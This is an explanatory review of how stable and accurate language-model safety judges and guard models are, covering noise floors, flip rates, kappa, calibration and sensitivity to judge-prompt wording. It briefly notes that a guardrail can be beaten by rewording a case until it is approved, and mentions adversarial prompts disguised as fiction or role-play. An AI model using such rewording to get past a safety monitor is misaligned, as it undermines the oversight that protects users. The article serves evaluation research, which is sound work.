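# How consistent are language models' judgments of harm, and how much do they depend on wording?

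## What is a harm judgment, and how is its stability measured?

A harm judgment is a language model's assessment of whether something is harmful or will turn out to be. The model may judge a user's request, a chatbot's reply, or a transcript of what an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) did on someone's computer. Developers and researchers collect thousands of these judgments because people cannot read every conversation a chatbot has or every transcript a safety test produces.

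The model that answers is often a *judge*, a general language model that follows written instructions, called the judge prompt, on what to assess and how to answer. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026), the judge prompt contains a safety policy, and the model reads the policy and an agent's transcript, then returns "safe" or "unsafe". A *guard model* needs less instruction because its developers have trained it specifically to classify text as safe or unsafe. Llama Guard, a well-known example, can screen both users' messages and a chatbot's replies. A *harm estimator* is a learned model that gives the probability that a harm described in ordinary language will occur. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes using one, called Scientist AI, to vet the actions of AI agents.

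A guardrail is a component that withholds any output or action whose estimated risk reaches a set threshold, and it would act on such answers directly. If an answer changes when someone rewords the case or runs the same computation again, the guardrail blocks an action one time and allows it the next. Anyone who wants a dangerous action approved can then keep rewording the case until the guardrail allows it.

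The answers come as verdicts, scores or probabilities. A verdict is a label such as "unsafe". A score is a number on a scale, say 7 out of 10 for severity, and the judge prompt usually fixes the meaning of a 7 only loosely. A probability makes a much stronger claim, because observed frequencies can contradict it. Guard models produce theirs in a roundabout way, which Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) describe in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*. A language model computes a raw score for every word it might print next. Researchers take the raw scores for the two label words, *u* for "unsafe" and *s* for "safe", and rescale them so that the results add up to 1:

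p(unsafe) = e^u / (e^u + e^s)

When *u* exceeds *s* by 2, the formula gives 0.88, but this does not guarantee that 88% of the texts with this value are unsafe. Liu and colleagues excluded commercial moderation services from their tests, reasoning that the scores those services return cannot simply be treated as probabilities.

### Harm labels and harmful events

A probability of harm can mean the probability that people would label a text harmful, or the probability that a specified harm will occur, such as a reader of the text suffering a burn within the week. The two can be very different. Almost everyone would label a post full of slurs harmful, though the chance that it leads to any particular injury may be tiny. A polite paragraph that gives the wrong dose of a medicine may seem harmless to most readers and still put someone in hospital.

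Most of the available experiments concern harm labels. Their benchmarks record how annotators labeled each text, and a model scores well when it gives the same labels. This is a sensible target for content moderation, where the policy depends on what people find acceptable. It is a weaker basis for estimating harm. A model could match the annotators on every text and still misjudge what will happen, since annotators are not forecasters and nobody checked whether the harm occurred.

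Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose training data for Scientist AI that makes a related distinction. They would record most ordinary text as a communication act, "someone claimed x", with its author, venue and date, and treat x itself as a separate statement whose truth the model has to infer. Under this scheme, an annotator's "this is harmful" is evidence that someone called the text harmful, and it bears on whether the text is harmful without settling the question. So far they have set out requirements for converting text this way but no finished algorithm, so whether a trained model would keep the claim separate from its truth is still an open question.

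### Flip rate and noise floor

The flip rate is the share of verdicts that change when a case or a judge prompt is altered. If paraphrasing 100 chatbot replies (rewording them in a way meant to preserve their meaning) changes 6 verdicts, the flip rate is 6%. Some of those 6 might have changed even without the paraphrase. The noise floor is the share of verdicts that change when the same prompt is run again. If 4 verdicts in 100 differ between two identical runs, the noise floor is 4%. Weng and colleagues subtract the noise floor from the flip rate to get the excess flip rate, here 2 percentage points, which is the only part that counts as an effect of the wording.

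Identical runs can produce different verdicts even when the user turns off the model's deliberate randomness. Language models normally pick each next word at random from a list of likely candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how often they pick the less likely ones. At temperature 0, the model should always pick the most likely word. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 cut the share of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. The remaining changes are usually attributed to how data centres process requests. Computers round when they add long lists of numbers, so the order of addition can alter the last digits, and that order depends on which other requests the server is processing at the same time. When two words are almost tied, a change in the last digit can determine which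 one the model picks. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured this instability on one cloud platform and describes these mechanisms as hypotheses.

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) reports another set of noise floors, for four models that assigned blame in everyday conflicts taken from an internet forum.

| Study | Judges | What the judge decides | Temperature | Noise floor |
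|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weng and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-V3.2, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.6-sol | whether an agent's conduct was safe | 0 | 0.7% to 6.8% |
| Ayyagari | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 | which of two answers is better | 0 | 0.13% to 9.7% |
| van Nuenen and Sachdeva | GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3, Qwen2.5-72B | who is at fault, in five categories | 0.4 | 3.9% to 13.4% |

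Only the top row is strictly about safety. It includes the most recent model in the group, GPT-5.6-sol, whose noise floor of 6.3% is nearly the highest in the row, so newer and larger models are not necessarily less noisy judges.

The figures are not quite comparable because they are calculated differently. Ayyagari ran every case ten times and took the share of all possible pairs of runs that disagree. If nine runs give "safe" and one gives "unsafe", 9 of the 45 pairs disagree, or 20% for that case. Weng and colleagues do the same with three runs. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also use three runs, but report the share of cases in which the verdicts were not all identical. A case where one of three verdicts differs from the other two therefore scores two-thirds on Weng and colleagues' measure and 100% on van Nuenen and Sachdeva's. On the pairwise measure, van Nuenen and Sachdeva's average of 8.3%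 would be roughly 5.5%.

An average flip rate also hides how unevenly the flips are spread across cases. In Ayyagari's main experiment on 500 difficult user prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave different verdicts in 4.9% of run pairs. Among the cases where its verdict ever changed, the rate was about 40%, so roughly one case in eight produced all the flips. A judge's noise floor depends on its prompt and cases, and a figure taken from another setting may be off by a factor of twenty. Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped on 2.9% of run pairs in a pilot where it compared the answers of two closely related models, and on 0.13% in the main experiment, where it compared ten assorted models with an older reference model and had to answer in a fixed format.

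Flip rates are better suited to verdicts than to probabilities. With a threshold of 0.5, a change from 0.49 to 0.51 counts as a flip, but a change from 0.55 to 0.95 does not. For a harm estimator, the size of the change is more informative than whether it crosses the threshold.

### Agreement beyond chance

Researchers also ask how often a judge agrees with people, with other judges, or with itself on a translated text. The plain percentage misleads when nearly everything is safe, because two judges who both say "safe" almost all the time will agree almost all the time, whatever they base it on. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

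κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of cases where the judges agree, and pₑ is the share expected if each judge assigned labels at random, at its own usual rates. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement at the level expected by chance.

Suppose two judges rate 100 responses and each flags one as harmful, but they flag different ones. They agree on the other 98, so pₒ is 0.98. Each labels 99% of responses "safe" and 1% "harmful", so the agreement expected by chance is 0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.9802. Kappa is then (0.98 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or about −0.01. The judges agree on 98% of responses but show no sign of a shared idea of harm. If they had flagged the same response, kappa would have been 1. When one label dominates, kappa still corrects properly for chance, but its value depends on very few cases.

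Krippendorff's alpha makes the same kind of correction for any number of raters, and it has the same weakness. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges assess chatbot replies in English and in five translations. Many of the replies gave advice in regulated fields such as finance. When judging whether these advice replies were refusals, Command-A gave matching answers across languages 99.89% of the time, but its alpha was 0.00. GPT-4o-mini's safety verdicts on the same replies matched 100% of the time, and the paper reports no alpha for them. Alpha is undefined when every verdict is the same, because the agreement expected by chance is also perfect and the formula divides zero by zero.

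Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that high raw agreement of this sort reflects the dominance of one label and does not prove that the judge is reliable. The replies included almost no refusals, so the corrected figure of zero doesn't show whether Command-A recognises refusals consistently or erratically. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting the raw percentage and the corrected figure side by side. A count of how often each label occurs makes both easier to interpret.

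### Calibration and coherence

Researchers can also test a model's probabilities for calibration, which is how closely they match observed frequencies. If a model is calibrated, about 20% of the replies to which it gives a 20% probability of being harmful are harmful. The usual summary measure is the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort the model's verdicts into bins by confidence, which is the probability the model gave to the label it chose. They take the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct verdicts in each bin, then average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of verdicts. For example, if a model gets 48 of 60 verdicts (80%) right at 95% confidence and 26 of 40 (65%) right at 65% confidence, the gaps are 15 points and zero, and the expected calibration error is 9 points.

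Liu and colleagues computed this error for nine guard models in 2024. The lowest average error was 14.4% on users' messages and 11.4% on chatbots' replies, and most of the mismatch came from overconfidence. Those models are old now, but a limitation of the design still applies. The study counted a judgment as correct if it agreed with the benchmark's label, so even an error of zero would have shown calibration to annotators' labels, not to harmful events. Good calibration also doesn't guarantee that a model is useful. If 3% of the replies in a collection are harmful, a model that assigns 3% to every reply is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell which replies are harmful.

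A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the rules of probability. A model that gives 10% to "this action will injure someone" and 15% to "this action will injure a child" is incoherent, since every injury to a child is an injury to someone. The rescaling inside a guard model makes "safe" and "unsafe" add up to 1 within one question, but it doesn't ensure that answers to separate questions are coherent. Coherent probabilities can also be badly wrong, such as 90% for heads and 10% for tails on a fair coin. Coherence is useful in practice because a tester can check it today with a few more questions, whereas checking calibration on rare harmful events requires a long record of outcomes.

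### Stability and correctness

Stability and correctness need separate measurements because a judge can be stable without being correct. A judge that labels every reply "safe" has a noise floor of zero, and paraphrasing a reply never changes its verdict. If people call 3 of 100 replies harmful, this judge agrees with them 97% of the time. Its kappa is 0, however, because chance agreement is also 97%. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) measures correctness with F1, which combines the share of flags that are justified with the share of true cases that are flagged, and measures stability with the agreement between repeated runs.

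Consistency and accuracy are partly linked. When a case has a right answer and the only possible verdicts are "safe" and "unsafe", exactly one of two conflicting runs is wrong. The error rate must therefore be at least half the pairwise noise floor, which is the rate at which two runs disagree. In Weng and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.4-mini had a noise floor of 6.8%, which means an error rate of at least 3.4%. A low noise floor doesn't guarantee a low error rate, because a judge can give the same wrong answer every time.

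Van Nuenen and Sachdeva point out that many moral questions have no defined correct answer, so nobody can dismiss a changed judgment as a departure from one. To handle this, Weng and colleagues use a benchmark in which each transcript has two human labels, one based on a strict reading of the rules and one on a lenient reading. They treat a case as ambiguous when the labels differ, and regard some variation in the model's judgment as legitimate. If the labels match, a judgment that changes after a mere rewording is a measurement failure.

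Measuring stability requires a way to tell a rewording from a change of substance. Replacing "must not" with "is prohibited from" in a safety policy should not change any verdict, but replacing it with "should avoid" relaxes the rule, so some verdicts should change, nearly all of them from "unsafe" to "safe". Weng and colleagues had three annotators compare original and rewritten policies on six points, including the force of each prohibition, its scope and its exceptions. They accepted a rewrite as equivalent only when all three annotators found all six points unchanged. They then tested the judges with both kinds of rewrite, because a judge that ignored the policy would pass the equivalence test but fail when the rules changed.

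It is harder to decide whether a verdict should stay the same when the case changes than when the policy does. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva expect the same verdict after they add a remark about warm weather to the story of a quarrel. They also add sentences such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing", and in those cases they don't count a changed verdict as an error. The sentence is rhetorical, but it also reports what other people thought, and a reasonable human judge might give that some weight.

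## How closely do models agree with people about what is harmful?

People disagree with one another about harm, which limits how closely we can expect a model to agree with them. A model that matches one person's labels on 80% of texts does about as well as another person would if two people also agree on 80%, but it is a poor judge if two people agree on 95%.

### Agreement among people

Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, built a dataset called AIMS by asking six university students to label prompts that were hard to classify automatically. The prompts came from WildGuardMix, an existing collection of safe and harmful requests to chatbots. Ferrao and colleagues trained three small classifiers on a tenth of the collection, ran them on the rest, and kept the prompts whose average predicted probability of harm was between 0.35 and 0.65. About 70% of these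 were adversarial, meaning that they disguised what the user wanted, for example as fiction or role-play. The students wrote a sentence on what they thought the user wanted and chose one of four labels, from "completely safe" to "completely harmful".

More than one student labelled 225 of the prompts. After Ferrao and colleagues merged the four labels into "safe" and "harmful", Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.55. If the two labels were about equally common, two students agreed on roughly 78% of these prompts. Most disagreements on the four-point scale were between neighbouring labels, but "uncertain safe" and "uncertain harmful" are neighbours, and a guardrail has to choose between them. Agreement would probably be higher on everyday prompts. Agreement on these prompts might have been lower if the students had not been free to set aside any they found too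 ambiguous. Ferrao and colleagues discarded 11% of the annotations, mostly for that or a similar reason.

The students' labels also differed from WildGuardMix's own on 27.5% of the prompts, with 15.2% changing from safe to harmful and 12.3% from harmful to safe. Changes from safe to harmful were more common among adversarial prompts (18.7%) than among the others (7.0%), so the original labelling had probably missed harm that the disguises concealed. A model that agreed with the students on every prompt would score only 72.5% against the original labels. To find out which labels were better, Ferrao and colleagues trained the same classifier on each set. Average F1, a measure of correctness, rose from 0.800 to 0.811 with the students' labels. The gain is small, but it suggests that the new labels are no worse than the old ones.

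Agreement can be lower still on political material. For *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd*, Wang, Khatiwada and colleagues (2026) recruited 34 crowd workers to label 1,000 randomly chosen posts about the 2024 US election, with three workers per post and written definitions for every label. Pairs of workers gave the same answer on hate speech 91% of the time, but kappa was only 0.32, because workers answered "no" to nearly every post and so would often have agreed by chance. For "speculation", meaning bold claims without credible evidence, kappa was 0.21.

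Workers' politics explained a little of this. Those further to the right were somewhat more likely to call a post hate speech and slightly less likely to call it speculation. But the sample included only three Republicans. The significance tests also treat some 3,000 labels as independent, although they all came from 34 people, so the pattern may reflect the habits of a few individuals.

In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026), Oesterling, Ren and colleagues looked for the reasons behind such disagreements in DICES, a dataset in which 123 people rated each of 350 chatbot conversations. They fitted a short list of rules to each rater's labels, of the form "unsafe if the conversation contains X and Y", and compared it with a list fitted to safety experts' labels.

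Some raters misread the task and flagged conversations in which the user said something vile, although the question was only whether the chatbot's reply was safe. Others used their own judgment where the instructions left gaps. For example, when the chatbot changed the subject instead of rebutting an offensive remark, some of them considered the reply unsafe because it let the remark pass, while the experts considered it safe. Some raters also objected to friendly follow-up questions that invited the user to say more about a harmful topic.

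People also disagree about harm because they hold different values. In one conversation, a user claimed that the Earth is flat and surrounded by a wall of ice, and the chatbot replied warmly before asking whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennial raters tended to call this unsafe, while older raters were more likely to accept it. Oesterling and colleagues warn against attributing such differences to age or education, since group averages are a poor guide to any individual.

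The reason for a disagreement affects how to interpret a model's score against human labels. If a rater misread the task, a model that disagrees can be right, but the benchmark still counts it as wrong. If raters disagree because the instructions didn't say how to label a response that changes the subject, a clearer policy would remove the disagreement. When people's values differ, no single label represents them all, and a majority vote hides the minority's view.

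### Agreement between models and people

In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) used GPT-4o to label 60,000 chatbot replies in twelve South Asian languages as safe, unsafe, refusal or ambiguous. Eighteen bilingual annotators then labelled 3,000 of the replies under guidelines that mirrored the judge prompt. Kappa between GPT-4o and the annotators was 0.64, or 0.67 when near misses, such as "ambiguous" against "unsafe", counted as partial agreement. Agreement among the annotators was also 0.67, apparently on the same measure, so GPT-4o agreed with them about as much as they agreed with one another.

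Some of the remaining disagreement may have little to do with harm. The guidelines defined "safe" to include a clear and appropriate refusal, but "refusal" was also a separate label, so a judge and an annotator could understand a reply the same way and still label it differently. But plain refusals are easy to recognise, which tends to raise kappa. A kappa over all four labels therefore doesn't show how well GPT-4o separates safe replies from unsafe ones.

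*MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots in the role of mental-health counsellor, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The judge rated the severity of the chatbots' conduct from 1 to 5, and any score of 2 or more counted as harmful. Two counselling experts independently marked 100 of the dialogues as harmful or not harmful. Where the experts gave a definite verdict, the judge agreed with one on 87% of dialogues and with the other on 80%, but kappa was only 0.33 and 0.39 respectively.

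The published percentages are precise enough to recover the counts behind them:

| | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and expert both say harmful | 75 | 63 |
| Only the judge says harmful | 5 | 14 |
| Only the expert says harmful | 7 | 4 |
| Neither says harmful | 4 | 9 |
| Raw agreement | 86.8% | 80.0% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Raw agreement if the judge always said "harmful" | 90.1% | 74.4% |

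Expert A found harm in 82 of 91 dialogues, so a judge that always answered "harmful" would have agreed with this expert more often than GPT-4o-mini did. Such a judge would have a kappa of zero. GPT-4o-mini's kappa with expert A is above zero because it recognised four of the nine dialogues that the expert considered harmless. Expert B considered 23 dialogues harmless, which made for a better test of whether a judge could tell harmful dialogues from harmless ones. GPT-4o-mini's raw agreement is lower with expert B than with expert A, but its kappa is higher.

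The same effect explains how IndicSafe's judge, GPT-4o, can have twice the kappa of GPT-4o-mini in the counselling study. Across all 60,000 replies, GPT-4o labelled 50.5% "safe", 18.7% "unsafe", 18.4% "refusal" and 12.4% "ambiguous". If the audited replies had a similar mix and the annotators used the labels at similar rates, chance agreement would be about 34%, and a kappa of 0.64 would correspond to raw agreement of about 76%. GPT-4o would then have agreed with people less often than GPT-4o-mini did, but on a task where chance agreement was much lower.

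Lee and colleagues describe their judge's alignment with the experts as strong, noting that it flagged more than nine in ten of the harmful dialogues. It was much worse at recognising harmless ones, flagging 5 of the 9 that expert A considered harmless and 14 of the 23 that expert B did. The threshold probably contributed, since a score of 2 means "minimal concern", which an expert might not call harmful. The numbers are also so small that clearing one more of expert A's nine harmless dialogues would have raised kappa from 0.33 to 0.41.

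Despite its low kappa with the experts, the judge may have done no worse than a third expert would have. Both experts gave a definite verdict on 86 dialogues. They agreed that 62 were harmful, and at least one of them saw no harm in each of the other 24. Expert A saw no harm in at most 9 of these and expert B in at most 23, so they can have agreed that there was no harm in at most 8. The experts therefore agreed on at most 70 of the 86 dialogues, or 81%, which is about how often the judge agreed with expert B.

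In *BABELSAFE* (2026), Zhao, Chen and colleagues had models set the labels and people check them, the reverse of the usual procedure. They extracted rules from 17 laws, draft laws and guidelines on AI, in 13 language settings, and generated requests and replies that either broke a rule or narrowly complied with it. Five models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen-3.5 Plus, Grok-4 and DeepSeek-V3.2) then decided whether each text broke its rule. Zhao and colleagues kept a text only if at least four of the five models agreed. Ten people whose first or primary language matched the text then judged each item in a sample of 1,040, with the rule in front of them.

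On average, 81.6% of the individual human verdicts matched the models' label. Agreement was 88.1% for simple requests, 82.8% for requests rewritten to sound professional or bureaucratic, and 72.6% for chatbot replies, which Zhao and colleagues deliberately placed near the boundary of the rule. These figures compare people with models, so they don't measure how often two people agreed.

Part of the mismatch on replies came from differences between individuals. When Zhao and colleagues took the majority verdict of the ten people, it matched the label for 82.7% of replies, up from 72.6% for individual verdicts. If every person had the same 72.6% chance of matching the label on every reply, independently of the others, a majority of ten would have matched about 89% of the time. The shortfall suggests that people systematically disagreed with the models on some replies. The people, who didn't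 need legal training, may have missed fine distinctions in a rule, or the models may have applied the rules more literally than their drafters intended.

Some of the BABELSAFE rules concern conduct, such as deploying a system without the required human oversight, so applying them is closer to judging an action than most content moderation is. But the people and models still judged a written request or reply. No judge in the studies in this section rated an AI agent's action before the agent carried it out, as a guardrail would have to.

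### Differences between kinds of text

A single agreement figure for a model can be misleading because agreement depends heavily on which texts the model judges. Ferrao and colleagues tested general models and guard models on five benchmarks. The table gives F1 scores for five of the models, rounded to two decimal places. A score of 1 is a perfect match with the benchmark's labels.

| Model | WildGuardTest (adversarial prompts) | XSTest (harmless prompts that sound dangerous) | AEGIS 2.0 (many harm categories) | ToxicChat (real conversations) | OpenAI Moderation | Average |
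|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Nemotron Safety 4B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.51 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| LlamaGuard 4 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.44 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

GPT-5.4's F1 score drops from 0.92 on XSTest to 0.68 on messages from real users. Some of the drop may come from the measure, because F1 tends to be lower when harmful cases are rare. This problem doesn't affect comparisons between models on the same benchmark, which show large differences. ShieldGemma has the lowest score in the table on WildGuardTest and the highest on OpenAI Moderation. The benchmarks probably define harm differently, in which case no model could match all of them perfectly. General ability seems to help only a little, since Nemotron, a guard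 model small enough to run on modest hardware, scores nearly the same as GPT-5.4 on average. Newer models have replaced GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the exact ranking is of limited use.

The kind of mistake a model makes also depends on the text it is judging. Ferrao and colleagues examined the errors of a classifier they had trained to state the user's purpose before giving a verdict. On WildGuardTest, 69% of its 205 errors were harmful prompts labelled safe, often because it had accepted a cover story. On ToxicChat, its 252 errors were more evenly split between harmful messages labelled safe and harmless ones labelled harmful, and many were harmless messages containing words associated with harm. In a few of those cases, the classifier flagged the message even though it had identified a harmless purpose, described in nearly the same words as those of a better-trained model that got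 the verdict right.

How often judges agree can also depend on which model wrote the text. Lee and colleagues had a second judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, reassess the counselling replies that GPT-4o-mini had judged. The two judges agreed on 62% of the replies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash but only 41% of those written by Llama 3.1 8B, with more than 500 replies in each group. Lee and colleagues were checking whether GPT-4o-mini favoured text from its own developer's models, and they found no sign that it did. The low agreement between the two judges, whichever model wrote the text, is more worrying.

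The way Lee and colleagues collected the conversations may account for some of that. A program playing the client kept revising its approach until GPT-4o-mini scored the conversation as harmful or the program had made five attempts. This favors conversations that GPT-4o-mini tends to flag, including any it flags by mistake, so a judge not used in the search would be expected to flag fewer of them. GPT-4o-mini scored between 91% and 99.7% of the attempts to elicit harmful behavior from the chatbots as successful, and those rates would probably have been lower with a different judge.

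### Agreement among models

Oesterling and colleagues had five models label replies about drugs and weapons from BeaverTails, a widely used safety dataset. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and three from the Qwen family. Every pair of models, including pairs from the same developer, disagreed on 10% to 20% of the replies. The models had no detailed labelling guidelines because BeaverTails doesn't supply any.

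In Wang and colleagues' election study, the models agreed with one another far more than people did. The six models, two each from the GPT, Gemini and Llama families, received the same written definitions as the crowd workers.

| Label | Kappa, two people | Kappa, two models | Kappa, one model and the majority of three people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conspiracy | 0.43 | 0.75 | 0.56 to 0.62 |
| Hate speech | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.28 to 0.46 |
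| Speculation | 0.21 | 0.58 | 0.26 to 0.37 |

Wang and colleagues interpret the high agreement among models as a sign that models label more systematically than people and could support human annotators. A model's kappa with the human majority is generally no lower than the kappa between two people. This comparison somewhat favors the models, because the majority label of three people varies less than one person's label. Agreement with people did not consistently depend on a model's size or cost. The smallest Llama model came closest to people on speculation, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most expensive model in the study, had the lowest kappa on conspiracy and hate speech.

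How strongly agreement between models suggests that they are right depends on whether they make the same mistakes. Suppose two judges each get 10% of yes-or-no cases wrong. If their mistakes are independent, they will agree on 82% of cases, and only about 1% of the verdicts they agree on will be wrong. If they make exactly the same mistakes, they will agree on every case, and 10% of those verdicts will be wrong, the same error rate as either judge alone.

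The election results allow a rough test of whether models make errors independently. If each model reproduced the people's verdict with random errors unrelated to the other models' errors, the correlation between two models would equal the product of their correlations with the people. Kappa behaves much like a correlation when both sides apply a label about equally often. For hate speech, the average kappa between a model and the people's majority is 0.38, so two models with independent errors should have a kappa of about 0.38 × 0.38, or 0.15. The observed kappa between models is 0.62, which suggests that their errors are related.

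Part of this gap arises because a majority of three people is an unreliable measure of what people in general think. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard correction for this, raises the expected figure for hate speech to about 0.25. For conspiracy, the corrected expectation is 0.51 and the observed figure is 0.75. For speculation, they are 0.20 and 0.58. The calculation is crude, especially for speculation, where the share of posts that the models flagged ranged from 33% to 59%. But the gaps are too large to dismiss, so the models have something in common that they don't share with the crowd workers.

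The models may agree with each other because they follow the instructions more faithfully than people do. The study's definition of hate speech included false statements that damage a person's reputation, which goes well beyond the everyday meaning of the term. A model that applied this definition literally would correctly flag some posts that most people would not consider hate speech. But the models may just as easily agree because they share biases from similar training data. High agreement is compatible with both explanations, and choosing between them requires labels carefully checked against the definition.

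Language models may also agree with each other because they rely on the same topics to judge harm. Oesterling and colleagues built simple models whose only input was which of 483 safety-related concepts, such as ammunition, a reply touched on. On a subset of the BeaverTails dataset, these models predicted GPT-4o's verdicts with 81% accuracy and the original human labels with about 90%, although they had no information about whether a reply encouraged the use of a weapon or warned against it. Two language models that rely on the same topics would agree with each other and with many human labels, but both would misjudge texts that treat a dangerous topic harmlessly.

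BABELSAFE offers more direct evidence because Zhao and colleagues kept only texts on which at least four of five leading models agreed. Ten people either split evenly or mostly disagreed with the models' label on 17.3% of the sampled replies. The replies were difficult by design, and the models may have been right about many of them. But the result shows that a consensus of models can't substitute for human labels on borderline cases, at least where the aim is to match what people think.

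Disagreement between models is more informative than agreement. Where cases have right answers, the average error rate of two judges must be at least half the rate at which they disagree, just as with two runs of a single judge. This minimum is 5% to 10% for the pairs of models that Oesterling and colleagues tested on BeaverTails. For the two judges in the counselling study, it is 19% on the replies by Gemini 2.5 Flash and 30% on those by Llama 3.1 8B. Agreement between judges does not set a similar upper limit on their error.

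### Calibration against human labels

The models in these studies returned labels or scores, so the results don't show whether texts that a model rates as 70% likely to be harmful are harmful about 70% of the time. Liu and colleagues (2024) tested this for guard models, but they relied on a single benchmark label per text, which is a questionable standard given how much people disagree about harm.

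If a benchmark records only the majority verdict, its calibration scores penalise models that reflect disagreement among people. Suppose seven in ten people would call each of 100 replies harmful. The benchmark labels all 100 "harmful". A model that gives each reply a 0.7 probability of being harmful matches people's opinions exactly, but its calibration error is 30 percentage points because it is right every time at 70% confidence. A model that gives each reply 0.99 has an error of 1 point, so developers who select models on this measure would favour it, even though its probabilities don't reflect the disagreement.

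On the replies sampled in BABELSAFE, the models' label matched the majority of people 82.7% of the time and an individual person 72.6% of the time. A judge that returned this label for every reply with 83% confidence would be well calibrated for predicting the majority's label, but about 10 points overconfident for predicting one person's.

Developers also have to decide whose opinion a judge's probability refers to. In DICES, Oesterling and colleagues found replies that the safety experts labelled safe although some raters had understandable reasons to object. A judge cannot be calibrated to both groups on such replies unless it gives a separate probability for each. With many ratings per text, developers could compare a judge's probability with the share of people who see harm. A dataset that keeps one label per text loses most of this information. AIMS also loses some, because its merged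 labels combine "uncertain harmful" with "completely harmful". Ferrao and colleagues suggest that future training methods should preserve these degrees of uncertainty.

Calibration to human labels can also fail when developers move a judge from a benchmark to ordinary use, because harmful texts are usually much rarer there. In the counselling study, expert B confirmed 82% of GPT-4o-mini's flags, but also considered about three-quarters of the dialogues harmful. By expert B's verdicts, the model flagged 94% of the harmful dialogues and 61% of the harmless ones. At those rates, if only 5% of dialogues were harmful, only about 8% of its flags would be correct. The model would probably flag fewer harmless dialogues in ordinary use, since the study's dialogues came from deliberate attempts to provoke harm. A developer would need human labels on a sample of ordinary dialogues to find out how many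 fewer.

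## How much does a verdict change when only the wording changes?

The wording can change in the judge prompt or in the text that the judge assesses. A developer writes the judge prompt once, and rewording it can shift all later verdicts in the same direction, which makes it unclear what a guardrail's threshold means. The text is new in each case, and its author may choose the wording to influence the verdict.

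### Rewording the judge prompt

Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, tested how the judge prompt affects verdicts on HarmBench, a benchmark of 400 requests for harmful content. Six chatbots answered each request once, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged every reply under 12 prompts that shared one definition of harm. A reply counted as harmful if it gave specific, actionable information enabling the behaviour in the request, and not harmful if it refused, redirected the user or stayed general.

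Half of the prompts asked the judge to split the reply into claims and assess each one, and the other half asked for a single overall assessment. Half gave the judge a persona, such as a senior safety evaluator, and the rest only stated the task. Zhang wrote three wordings for each of the four combinations.

The share of DeepSeek V3's replies that the judge called harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a swing of 24.2 percentage points. The average swing for the six chatbots was 13.4 points. When Zhang compared only prompts with the same structure and the same use of a persona, the average was still 10.8 points, and the largest swing was 20.1, again for DeepSeek V3.

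The shortest prompts show how small the differences in wording were. These three opening instructions all ask for an overall assessment without a persona:

| Opening instruction | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Evaluate AI model responses for harmful content using a structured rubric." | 31.8% | 18.1% | 4.7% |
| "Assess AI responses for potential harmfulness using rubric-based evaluation." | 20.3% | 10.9% | 5.0% |
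| "Determine whether AI responses contain harmful content based on a rubric." | 37.5% | 21.8% | 5.2% |

The wording "potential harmfulness" produced the lowest rate for two of these chatbots, although it should cover more replies than "harmful content" if the two differ in meaning. Zhang only outlines the rest of each prompt, which presents the request and the reply, so that text may account for part of the difference.

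The third wording produced the highest harmful rate in all four combinations. Averaged over combinations and chatbots, its rate was 17.0%, compared with 11.0% for the first wording and 8.4% for the second. Zhang points to the persona in some of the third wordings, a "seasoned content safety specialist", as a possible reason. But the third wordings without a persona produced rates about as high, so the persona can't be the whole explanation.

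Zhang did not rerun any prompt, so the experiment's noise floor is unknown. This matters less for a harmful rate than for a flip rate, because random changes in opposite directions mostly cancel out. Suppose 7% of verdicts changed between identical runs, about the highest noise floor that Weng and colleagues measured. The harmful rates from 12 identical runs on 400 replies would then typically span about 3 points. Noise could therefore explain the swings for GPT-4.1 (2.1 points) and perhaps MiniMax M2 (4.2 points), but not the swings of more than 13 points for the other four chatbots. Because opposite changes cancel out, a swing can also understate the number of changed verdicts. Two prompts whose harmful rates differ by 24 points must disagree on at least about 24% of the replies.

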